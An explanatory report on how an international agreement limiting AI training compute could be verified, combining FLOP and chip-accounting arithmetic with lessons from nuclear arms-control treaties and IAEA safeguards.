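# National intelligence and independent verification in agreements to limit AI training compute

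## What must a verifier know to enforce a limit on training compute?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does per second. In an agreement to limit training compute, two or more states, or a state and the companies under its laws, would promise not to train any model with more than an agreed number of FLOP, or to do so only under supervision. No states have made such an agreement so far, but researchers have been working on how to verify one since at least 2023.

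Much of the difficulty in limiting training compute lies in checking compliance. A state that cannot tell whether its rival is keeping the agreement has a reason to break it first. It has broadly two ways to check. Its intelligence agencies can watch from outside, using satellites, intercepts and informants, without the rival's consent. Or, with the rival's consent, inspectors can enter the data centres (the buildings that house the chips, with their power supply and cooling) and examine the machines and records. How well each method works depends on what the verifier needs to know.

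### Why compute

Training an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy leaving little trace, but computing power comes from physical chips. An AI chip is a specialised data-centre processor for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early technical design for checking rules on training, based on these chips (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022). A large training run uses hundreds or thousands of AI chips for weeks or months, so it has a physical footprint, and the organisations that can afford one are mostly big enough to regulate. The amount of compute also loosely tracks what the finished model can do.

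The chips also have few suppliers. Shavit mentions Nvidia, Google and AMD as designers, and even fewer companies can manufacture at this level, so a verifier could in principle count many of the chips as they leave the factory. This argument is weaker for China. President Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "China makes chips too," according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks the Chinese are probably many years behind, according to an interview covered in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Even if he is right, when a state owns the factories, its rival also has to check their sales records.

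Shavit acknowledges that a compute limit leaves gaps. Small models can also do harm, and a developer can train them on a few consumer graphics cards, which no government could police without searching people's homes. Anyone who holds a large model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can copy them undetectably and run them on much less powerful hardware than the training required, so a verifier that learns of a forbidden run a year late may be too late to matter. A compute limit also assumes that the most dangerous models will continue to need the largest training runs, and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether they will.

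### A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree that neither will allow a training run above 10^26 FLOP in its territory unless it declares the run and lets the other state monitor it. The number is only illustrative, and real negotiators would argue over it.

An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP/s in the number format that developers commonly train in, and a real run gets perhaps 40% of that because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes some 2.9 million chip-days. B could complete it with 32,000 H100s in three months, or with 8,000 in a year. A coarser number format would roughly double each chip's speed and halve the number of chips needed in either case. Since B will probably own chips of several makes, it helps to convert them all into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing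 power.

The limit applies to chips multiplied by time, so a count of chips on one day is of little use, and the verifier needs to know what the chips did over months. The verifier also needs a rule for where one run ends and the next begins. B could stop at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, save the weights, resume a month later and call the continuation a new run. Unless the compute from every stage of a model's training is added together, B can repeatedly exceed the ceiling without technically breaking the agreement.

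### Is the declaration true, and is it complete?

The agreement would start from a declaration, in which the monitored party (the state or company whose compliance is in question) reports its chips, sites and training runs. The verifier judges whether that party complies. It could be an international agency, another state, or, if the monitored party is a company, a domestic regulator. In the example, A and B could verify each other or use an agency they both accept.

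Shavit describes the monitored party as a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. This assumption is useful because the verifier then needs only a high enough chance of catching a violation to deter it, not certainty. It is also fairly optimistic, since a state that no longer cares about appearing compliant can leave the agreement, and no verifier can prevent that.

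Now take B's declaration. It can mislead in two ways, and they call for quite different work.

The first possibility is that B has described a real site falsely. Suppose B declares a data centre with 20,000 H100s and states that over the past year they ran a chatbot for customers and trained one model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. At the rate assumed above, the site could have done about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in that year, so the declared training accounts for about 12% of its capacity. The verifier has to find out how the rest was used. Because the site is declared, the verifier can go there to count the chips, ask for the logs and interview the staff. Walking through the building will not be enough, because, as Shavit points out, training a harmless model and training a dangerous one take the same hardware and differ at most in the code and the data. He proposes that each chip occasionally save a snapshot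 of the weights in its memory, while the owner keeps a record of every training run. Inspectors would then take a random sample of chips and test whether the records account for the snapshots. He intends this to work without B handing over its models or training data. But he presents the proposal as a set of research problems to solve, and says that its guarantees would have to be weakened if some of them prove unsolvable.

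The second possibility is that everything in B's declaration is correct but it omits a site holding 32,000 chips. If B declares ten data centres and inspectors account for every chip in them, they still don't know whether B has others. Confirming one undeclared site full of chips would show that the declaration was incomplete, whereas years of finding nothing are only weak evidence that it was complete. How weak depends on how hard anyone looked and what methods they used.

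The third part of Shavit's design addresses this problem by having the countries that make chips track each one through the supply chain, so that an owner could not secretly amass more and understate the total. The figures in the example give a rough idea of how complete the tracking must be. An H100 contributes about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per day, so if the verifier cannot account for *u* H100-equivalents, the largest secret run it cannot rule out over *T* days is about 3.5 × 10^19 × *u* × *T*. To exclude a secret run of 10^26 FLOP within a year, it must account for all but about 8,000 H100-equivalents. That is somewhat too strict, because a large run needs fast connections between chips, and 8,000 chips scattered across forty universities would not easily train one model. Chips sold before tracking begins could add to *u*. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands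 of AI chips, many without the security features that his scheme needs and some perhaps impossible for governments to locate.

B's missing chips could also be outside B. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, and The Straits Times reported that the new limits extend to overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. A declaration that lists only the chips on a state's own territory would omit capacity rented abroad, and the drafters of an agreement would have to decide who declares it.

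### Inspectors and agencies

The verifier's own means are the sources it can use without any intelligence agency: inspections, instruments that it installs, records, interviews, public data, and data that it buys, such as commercial satellite images. National intelligence is what a state's agencies collect by satellite, interception, informants and trade monitoring, which they may or may not share. A photograph of the same building may come from either, but the two differ in who holds the information and whether anyone can oblige the holder to hand it over.

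National technical means is an older and narrower term, which American and Soviet negotiators wrote into the nuclear treaties of 1972. It covers remote monitoring with a state's own systems, mainly satellites and radar, and excludes spies. Some papers on AI agreements extend it to whistleblowers, customs data and financial data. The treaty sense is more useful, because the wider one obscures what matters most to an international verifier, which is whether it will ever see the information. An engineer who knows of an undeclared site might tell one of the verifier's inspectors, or might tell a foreign agency, which may keep the information secret for years to protect the engineer. Customs records can be public, for sale or secret.

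The verifier's own means have an obvious advantage at declared sites, because B has let inspectors in and they can examine the machines directly. Inspectors with full rights of access to an undeclared site still have to know where it is. Inspectors should therefore check whether B's declaration is true, and intelligence agencies whether it is complete, though this division is only rough. Chip sales and electricity bills can point to an undeclared site without any spying, and an informant inside a declared data centre may know that its logs are false.

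A government has powers over its own companies that it lacks over another state. Shavit treats domestic oversight as a separate case, in which regulators can require companies to keep records and can pursue civil or criminal penalties against those that break the rules.

### Where the United States and China stand

The obvious candidates for A and B have agreed to talk about AI, and so far to little else. Their economic teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026. According to China's Ministry of Commerce, in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Bessent and the Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng set up an AI dialogue there and held its first session. When President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington ended on 25 September, the White House announced the dialogue together with a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, as AFP's *US, China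 to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) relates. The next exchange was to follow by November. (The American side writes "super intelligence", or SI, where everyone else writes AI.)

Neither of these has a mechanism for verification or enforcement. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026), a magazine on defence and strategy, classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidents, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. It argues that arms control is unlikely to follow soon because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, cheating on an AI agreement would be hard to detect, and neither power is keen to disclose what it has. The last two objections apply fully to a compute limit, since there is nothing to check without disclosure. VOA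 (2026), citing Reuters, reported in mid-November that the channel was not yet operational and that officials were still relying mostly on direct contact.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". The readout contains nothing about compute, declarations or inspections.

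Bessent claimed more for the American side, telling CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this. Neither government has explained publicly how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* also points out. The promise would be hard to monitor anyway, because it concerns how armies use AI, regardless of the compute used in training, and includes no quantity that a verifier could count.

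Trump's own announcement is closer to the subject. On 20 November he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though KJZZ found no details on what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The guardrails might one day include a limit on training, but there is little reason to expect one yet, since Trump declared the same week, as VOA reported, that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

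Meanwhile, the United States limits Chinese compute without seeking China's agreement. Besides the new chip rules of 16 November, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration that month pledging to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technologies, according to VOA. Export controls of this kind do not require any declaration from China or give anyone the right to enter a Chinese data centre, so they do not supply the inspections that an agreement would need. Trump and Xi are due to meet once more in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

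## How have nuclear treaties divided the work between intelligence agencies and inspectors?

Governments have been verifying nuclear agreements for more than fifty years. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews that record for lessons about AI. Uranium resembles AI chips in that it has lawful civilian uses and private companies hold some of it, so verifiers have had to look for violations among a great deal of permitted activity. But uranium gives off radiation and leaves particles behind, which has helped inspectors greatly, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI.

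Negotiators have divided the work in four ways: leaving all of it to satellites, supplementing satellites with inspectors at declared bases, building a shared network of sensors, and setting up an international inspectorate that depends on intelligence agencies for tips.

### Satellites alone

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the two agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted defences against missiles. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) stopped the construction of new fixed launchers for land-based long-range missiles and capped the number of launchers on submarines. Neither agreement gave either side the right to inspect the other. According to Baker, the Soviets had rejected inspections for fear of espionage. The State Department's summary in *Strategic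 Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research into how to verify an agreement without access to the other side's territory.

Both texts contain the same three rules. Each side would check compliance with its own national technical means, neither would interfere with the other's, and neither would use "deliberate concealment measures" to defeat them. In effect, each government accepted that the other would photograph its missile bases from orbit. The concealment rule did not require either side to change its existing construction or overhaul practices, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could presumably continue to do so. The American delegation seems to have worried about this, because it stated for the record that it considered it important to apply the rule to submarines in port.

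The limits suited verification by satellite. The Interim Agreement counted launchers, which on land meant silos, because a silo is hard to hide from a satellite, whereas a missile can be hidden in a large shed. The ABM Treaty allowed 100 launchers within 150 kilometres of the capital, with radars in a few complexes no more than three kilometres across. Mobile launchers were harder to deal with. The United States wanted to ban land-based ones but withdrew the proposal to get the Interim Agreement signed, and announced that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

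Satellites cannot count FLOP, so two states that wanted to verify a compute limit the way the United States and the Soviet Union verified their 1972 arms agreements would have to limit something visible instead. They could perhaps limit the number or size of large data centres, but they would have to accept that this tracks training only loosely.

Governments can also disagree about what photographs show, so the 1972 agreements set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where each side could raise doubts about compliance and offer information "on a voluntary basis". The two governments accused each other of building radars that violated the ABM Treaty, and President Reagan accused the Soviets of using former missile sites in ways SALT I prohibited. Baker finds these cases too ambiguous to show much about how well the monitoring worked. The ABM Treaty ended when the United States withdrew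 in June 2002, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

### Inspectors at declared bases

From 1987, nuclear treaties used inspectors as well as satellites. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of that year banned missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and START I (1991) and New START (2010) reduced the number of long-range ones. Under all three, each side gave the other a list of where its missiles or bombers were and updated it as they were moved or destroyed. Each side could check the other's list with between 10 and 28 inspections a year, depending on the treaty. Baker notes that most of the inspectors' work was as simple as counting things and measuring their length. Inspectors went only to sites on the list, so finding anything hidden elsewhere was left to satellites and presumably spies.

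Several other rules made satellites and inspections more useful to each other. START I required different types of missile to look different, so that a photograph or a visit could show which type was present. Some treaties required a party to open roofs and display weapons to the other side's satellites. Treaties also restricted where certain equipment could be, and these restrictions are probably the most useful precedent for AI. If missiles are allowed only at listed bases, one clear photograph of a missile elsewhere shows a violation without anyone having to count the whole arsenal.

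A draft AI agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt work on superhuman AI, takes the same approach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An agency that found a few hundred chips in a warehouse would not need to prove what the chips had been used for.

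The INF Treaty and START I also allowed more intrusive monitoring at three missile assembly plants. Thirty monitors lived beside each plant and watched its exits around the clock. They measured or X-rayed anything large enough to contain a banned missile, but they could not enter the plant. The negotiators of New START dropped this monitoring, reportedly because it cost a lot and added little.

Under these three treaties, one side has accused the other of serious, secret cheating only once. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of developing and testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and later withdrew from the treaty. By the American government's own account, this accusation came about five years after development began. Baker still tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, because Russia needed roughly two more years to finish testing, the missile may have been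 impossible to recognise as a violation until late in the programme, and years afterwards Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100.

Five years was acceptable because missiles take so long to develop and deploy. In the earlier example, a forbidden training run could be over in three months. A record of catching missile programmes in time is therefore weak evidence that the same agencies would catch a training run in time.

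Inspections under New START stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped exchanging data (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026), although both sides said they were still observing the numerical limits. From then until the treaty expired in February 2026, the United States had to rely on its own intelligence to estimate the size of Russia's strategic nuclear forces.

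Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, said in WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* that American intelligence can establish on its own whether Russia is breaking its promises. The American intelligence community was less confident about SORT, a treaty the two countries signed in 2002. SORT had no verification of its own and in practice relied on START I, which was still in force. The intelligence community concluded that without START I it could not verify Russian compliance with confidence, though it expected Russia to comply anyway because of what the arsenal cost to maintain. Both judgements may be right about different things. Silos, submarines and bombers are visible from above, but a missile can carry several warheads under one nose cone, and inspectors counted those under New START. Data centres are even harder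 to verify from outside, because nobody can see how many chips they hold or what the chips are doing.

Nothing has replaced New START. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman complained that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

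### A shared network for nuclear tests

An international organisation can also do the detection. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions, and the organisation preparing for its entry into force runs the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations. Three kinds of station detect waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and a fourth samples the air for radioactive particles. Analysts can locate an explosion from when the waves arrive at different stations, or by using a wind model to trace the particles back to their source. The organisation sends its raw data and analysis to all member states, so a country with no satellites receives the same readings as the United States.

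The treaty is still not in force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. The network operates anyway, and it detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Baker estimates that it accounted for about $100 million of the organisation's budget in 2020.

If the treaty took effect, any member could request an inspection at the site of a suspected test. Article IV allows the request to rest on data from the network, technical information from a state's national technical means, or both. It repeats the 1972 condition that states must use those means in line with recognised principles of international law. If at least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's executive council approved the request, inspectors would search the site for radioactive material, cavities and aftershocks.

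This gives national technical means a role they did not have in the bilateral treaties. Under the 1972 agreements, each superpower watched the other and drew its own conclusions. Under the test ban, a state that wanted an inspection based on its satellite images would have to persuade 30 governments, some of them unfriendly, and would probably have to show them at least part of its evidence. The article refers only to technical information, so a spy's report alone could not support a request.

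The network could work because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground and sea thousands of kilometres away. Training a model has no such effect, so although states could jointly own satellites or pool other data about data centres, the signals they shared would be much weaker.

### Safeguards on declared material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the nuclear arrangement most similar to a compute agreement. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, almost all states without nuclear weapons promised not to make any and accepted the IAEA's checks, called safeguards. From the early 1970s, each signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement based on a common template.

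Inspectors audit the state's own list of nuclear facilities and its accounts of the uranium and plutonium in them, comparing the accounts with what they can count, weigh and sample. They leave seals on containers and cameras in the rooms to monitor the material between visits. They aim to notice if a "significant quantity", the IAEA's estimate of how much material one bomb takes, goes missing. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. Critics consider these estimates too high. For the most sensitive material, inspectors take enough random samples for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion. They return every one, three or twelve months, depending on how soon the material could end up in a weapon. A verifier of compute would also need to define a significant quantity, which in the example of states A and B would be the 8,000 H100-equivalents worked out earlier.

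Baker found no publicly known case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Inspectors may have deterred such attempts, or states that wanted a bomb may have had an easier way to get one. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under comprehensive safeguards agreements, and the IAEA did not learn of them through safeguards.

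The safeguards of the 1970s were not designed to find secret nuclear plants. Experts have given several reasons why the negotiators left such a large gap, though Baker warns that these experts usually cite little evidence. Most states seemed technically incapable of running a complete production line in secret. Governments would not have accepted inspectors who could go anywhere, and the IAEA had no good way to search. The negotiators also assumed that national intelligence agencies would find a secret plant and report it.

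In a 1983 publication on the aims and limits of safeguards, the IAEA still considered it probable that intelligence services would detect any significant undeclared facility. It added that the state that made the discovery would be free to tell the IAEA's board. The state could also have kept the discovery to itself, because no nuclear treaty obliges an intelligence agency to share what it knows. In practice, sharing has been voluntary, informal and inconsistent.

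### What Iraq changed

Iraq was party to the NPT and had IAEA inspectors visiting its declared sites. It also had a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly in buildings next to the ones they inspected, and it came close to building a bomb. The outside world learned of this only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The inspectors had missed the programme, and so, in effect, had the intelligence agencies that were supposed to report it. Rafael Grossi, who now heads the IAEA, wrote some years before his appointment that Iraq was as significant for safeguards as Chernobyl was for safety.

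The IAEA began by using powers it already had. It asked for the designs of new facilities earlier, and its inspectors started wiping surfaces with cloths and sending the cloths to laboratories that can detect tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. It also started using satellite images in the 1990s.

The IAEA always had the power to demand special inspections at undeclared sites, but in practice it did so only when it already had credible evidence of a violation and the state was refusing to cooperate. Such a demand amounts to a public accusation. The IAEA did not carry out a special inspection even after Israel bombed a building in Syria and newspapers speculated that it had been a reactor.

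The Additional Protocol of 1997, which each state may add to its safeguards agreement, lowered that threshold. A state that adopts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges, research that uses no nuclear material and the other buildings on a nuclear site. The IAEA can visit any of these at 24 hours' notice. It can also ask to take samples almost anywhere else in the country, which comes close to what the Chemical Weapons Convention calls a challenge inspection. A state may reply that it cannot provide access, but it must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors at a neighbouring location or by other means.

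The wider declarations help even if a state lies in them. Once a state has to declare its centrifuge workshops, finding a hidden one is strong evidence that the state is hiding something else too, because a peaceful country has little reason to hide such a workshop.

It is harder to judge how well the protocol works. Baker counts no major failure under it but calls it nearly untested, because no state is known to have built a secret plant for nuclear material while the protocol was in force there. In the closest case, the IAEA took samples at three suspected sites in Iran while Iran was applying the protocol, and found processed uranium at all three, which Iran struggled to explain.

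Adopting the Additional Protocol is voluntary, and many states have not done so. For states with only the older comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA does not claim that undeclared facilities are absent. Often it cannot make that claim even where the protocol applies. In 2021 it was still working on the question for 60 of the 132 states concerned. Establishing that a state's declarations are complete takes a long time, even for an agency with half a century of practice and about $150 million a year for verification.

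Negotiators of a compute agreement could easily repeat the 1970s assumption that intelligence agencies would find whatever states failed to declare. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, member states' intelligence and law-enforcement agencies locate existing chips. Unlike the early nuclear safeguards, the draft also provides for challenge inspections and for tracking newly made chips, so it does not depend on the agencies alone.

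### Who found the undeclared plants?

According to Baker, the IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four states, and none of these investigations began mainly or entirely with its own routine process. In North Korea, Syria and Iran, they began mainly or entirely with tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the UN Security Council had given inspectors powers far beyond the usual ones because of the country's defeat in war.

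Western agencies told the IAEA about an undeclared reactor in Syria only after Israel had bombed it, and they named three other suspected sites. The IAEA concluded several years later that the destroyed building had "very likely" been a reactor. Part of the evidence that Syria was hiding something came from its own answers. Syria said it had bought a large amount of barite, a mineral, to shield radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers gave the purpose as acid filtration. Inspectors could catch this contradiction, but they could no longer examine the reactor itself.

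The role of intelligence agencies is less clear in the Iranian cases. An Iranian dissident group usually gets credit for revealing the first two secret facilities, though some analysts argue that American intelligence had informed the IAEA earlier. In 2009 Iran itself notified the IAEA of another enrichment plant, reportedly because it had learned that Western intelligence already knew about it. Tips from intelligence agencies also appear to have led inspectors to at least some of the three sites where they later found uranium particles.

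North Korea is among the three, but it is also the best example of what inspectors can discover without help from intelligence agencies. It accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1992 and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the declared plant as part of their routine work. The composition of the plutonium and waste pointed to several operations, so North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite images then showed two places where it seemed to have hidden waste from the undeclared operations. Early in 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both, which North Korea refused.

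The measurements therefore showed that the declaration was false, and the images suggested where the missing evidence might be. An audit can show that material is unaccounted for without showing where it went. Similarly, a verifier of compute might find that a state had bought 50,000 chips and declared 40,000, but not know where the other 10,000 were.

Three cases out of four support only a limited conclusion. The sample contains only places that the IAEA investigated, so it leaves out any facility that both the agencies and the inspectors missed, and it cannot show how often agencies fail. Baker lists seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while in the NPT. The IAEA failed to notice the efforts of the other three, Libya, South Korea and Yugoslavia, at the time. Intelligence agencies failed as well in Iraq, the most dangerous of the seven before 1991. Almost all the evidence also comes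 from states without an Additional Protocol in force, where inspectors had few means of searching for themselves.

Baker has other reasons to think the tips are irreplaceable. The experts the paper cites agree, and agencies can intercept messages, recruit informants and take sharper pictures than an inspectorate can. But no tip settled any of the cases by itself. A state can dismiss a foreign agency's report as a forgery, but particles that inspectors collected from its own building are harder to dismiss.

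### Iran after the strikes

Iran now shows what the IAEA can verify when a state bars inspectors from most of its sites. Before June 2025 inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day. On 13 June Israel began a bombing campaign, which the United States joined, and Iran then stopped admitting inspectors to the damaged sites. CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* reports that they could still visit some other sites that autumn. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that by November inspectors could visit only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr, where they had been in September.

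The IAEA has precise figures for the enriched uranium Iran held on the day the bombing started, but almost no information since then. Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and in theory enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the agency cannot say where this material is or what state it is in, nor can it for another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The IAEA says it has lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken sequence of counts, seals and camera records that lets an inspector assume last month's figure still holds.

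In its report of 13 November, the IAEA said it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this is not a finding that Iran has diverted anything. But the IAEA may report a state when it cannot verify compliance, even without proof of a violation. In September its board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years.

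If inspectors return, they can weigh whatever uranium Iran shows them and compare it with the earlier figures. A compute verifier would be worse off after a similar absence. Even if it found every chip in place, it would not know what the chips had computed in the meantime unless it had a record that the owner could not have altered.

The United States has meanwhile tried to fill the gap through national intelligence, offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work. Iran called the offer appalling and suggested it might tempt IAEA inspectors to spy for Washington. Grossi replied that his staff would protect confidential information. Iran's suspicion has some basis, since military action has followed IAEA findings twice in eighteen months. A state that expects inspections to help its enemies choose targets has a reason to refuse them, even if it is hiding nothing.

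One Iranian site fits neither the declared nor the undeclared category. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day, and they have never been to the plant. The IAEA does not know exactly where it is. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that diplomats suspect it is in a network of tunnels. Satellite images have shown vehicles moving near the tunnels, but inspectors cannot tell from the images whether the plant contains nuclear material.

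## What does a declared list of chips and sites achieve, and how can it be checked?

A declaration under a compute agreement would work much like a company's inventory. In a 2023 scheme that Baker adapted from nuclear verification, each state would tell an international organisation which advanced AI chips are on its territory, along with their locations, specifications and serial numbers, and keep this information up to date. It would also list the machines that make such chips. The chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, warehouses and plants that destroy old chips, or in transit between these for a limited time. Baker says the scheme is meant to show that methods states have already accepted for nuclear weapons could work for chips, and is not a policy proposal.

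To enforce a limit on training, the verifier would need more than a list of chips and sites. For each site, it would need to know the owner and the power capacity, which limits how many chips the site can run. It would need a record of every chip transfer, with the date and buyer, and of every chip that broke or was scrapped. It would also need a list of all training runs above a threshold set well below the limit, so that it could add up the stages of a run that stops and resumes.

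No single company could complete the whole declaration. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from a research organisation that estimates the world's computing power for AI, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which could list the chips but may not know what their customers trained on them. The declaration would have to match the owner's list of chips with the customer's list of training runs. It helps that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

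Governments may not want to tell a rival where their data centres are, but Baker points out that they have accepted doing so for nuclear power plants and even nuclear weapon bases.

### Why a false list still helps

As with the lists of missile bases, state B violates the agreement by omitting any site it should have declared, whatever the chips there were computing.

A list also commits B to details that a single observation can refute. Take the declared site with 20,000 H100s from the earlier example. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, because the servers and the building also need power. The site should therefore draw about 28 megawatts at most. If the grid operator has been supplying 60 megawatts, B would have to explain the difference. Serial numbers can also reveal a false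 entry. If B lists a chip at this site but it is found in a repair shop abroad, at least that line of the declaration is false.

If B lied about its chips, it would have to keep its list consistent with its electricity bills, purchase records and employees' accounts for years, and foreign companies hold some of those records. A vague statement that B has "about 100,000 chips at various sites" would leave almost nothing to contradict. The verifier should therefore insist on detail even in entries it won't have time to check, since B can't know in advance which ones will be checked.

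None of this reveals a site that B has left out, so the verifier also has to compare the list with how many chips B ought to have.

### Balancing the accounts

From the day the accounts begin, B's declared holdings should equal:

*opening stock + chips produced + imports − exports − chips retired*

Worldwide, imports and exports cancel out. The comparison is of little use if B supplies every figure, so the verifier needs someone else's record for each one.

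| Figure | Independent record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | Instruments in the factory; deliveries from memory and packaging suppliers; the chipmaker's revenue | A state can keep foreigners out of its own factories |
| Imports | Customs records of the exporting country; sellers' order books | Goods can arrive through third countries |
| Exports | The buyer's declaration and customs records | The buyer's country may not have joined |
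| Chips retired | Destruction in front of an inspector or a camera | Owners can report working chips as broken |
| Holdings | Electricity records; satellite images; visits | Power and images give only a rough count |

The memory suppliers are useful because an AI chip needs stacks of very fast memory, which usually come from a different company and are joined to the chip at a packaging plant. If B's chipmaker received enough memory for 1.1 million chips and declares 1 million, the verifier can ask about the remaining memory. The explanation may be innocent, such as spare stock or a bad batch.

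Epoch AI's work gives an idea of how accurate such counts are without access to company records. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes the company's reported revenue, splits it among chip models and divides by estimated prices. For Amazon's Trainium chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* starts from an estimated 1.3 million chips in two large data centres and assumes that these are perhaps half the total. Most of the resulting 90% ranges extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. Estimates based on electricity capacity are somewhat more precise. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, from which Epoch AI estimates 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Part of the uncertainty is over which chips OpenAI was using, which a declaration would settle.

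Even if sellers and buyers both keep perfect records, the dates in them have to match. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales at about 16 million H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2025 and 20 million by the end of the year. That is more than 40,000 a day in the fourth quarter, compared with the 32,000 needed for a three-month secret run. If sellers record a day's shipments on Monday and buyers record them on Tuesday, the two sets of records will differ by more chips than a secret run needs. The accounts therefore need a separate entry for chips in transit, with a limit on how long chips can stay there.

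### What one per cent hides

A list that is 99% complete sounds good. But if the stock is 10 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1% is 100,000 chips. At 10^15 FLOP/s each and 40% use, they could do the following in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

*100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP*

This is three times the ceiling, and the real stock is much larger than 10 million. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 12 million H100-equivalents had been sold by mid-2025. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. A Russian news report on the finding, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Multiplying 12 million by 2.6 gives about 31 million by mid-2026. Epoch AI has not published this rough figure, which includes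 chips that have since failed.

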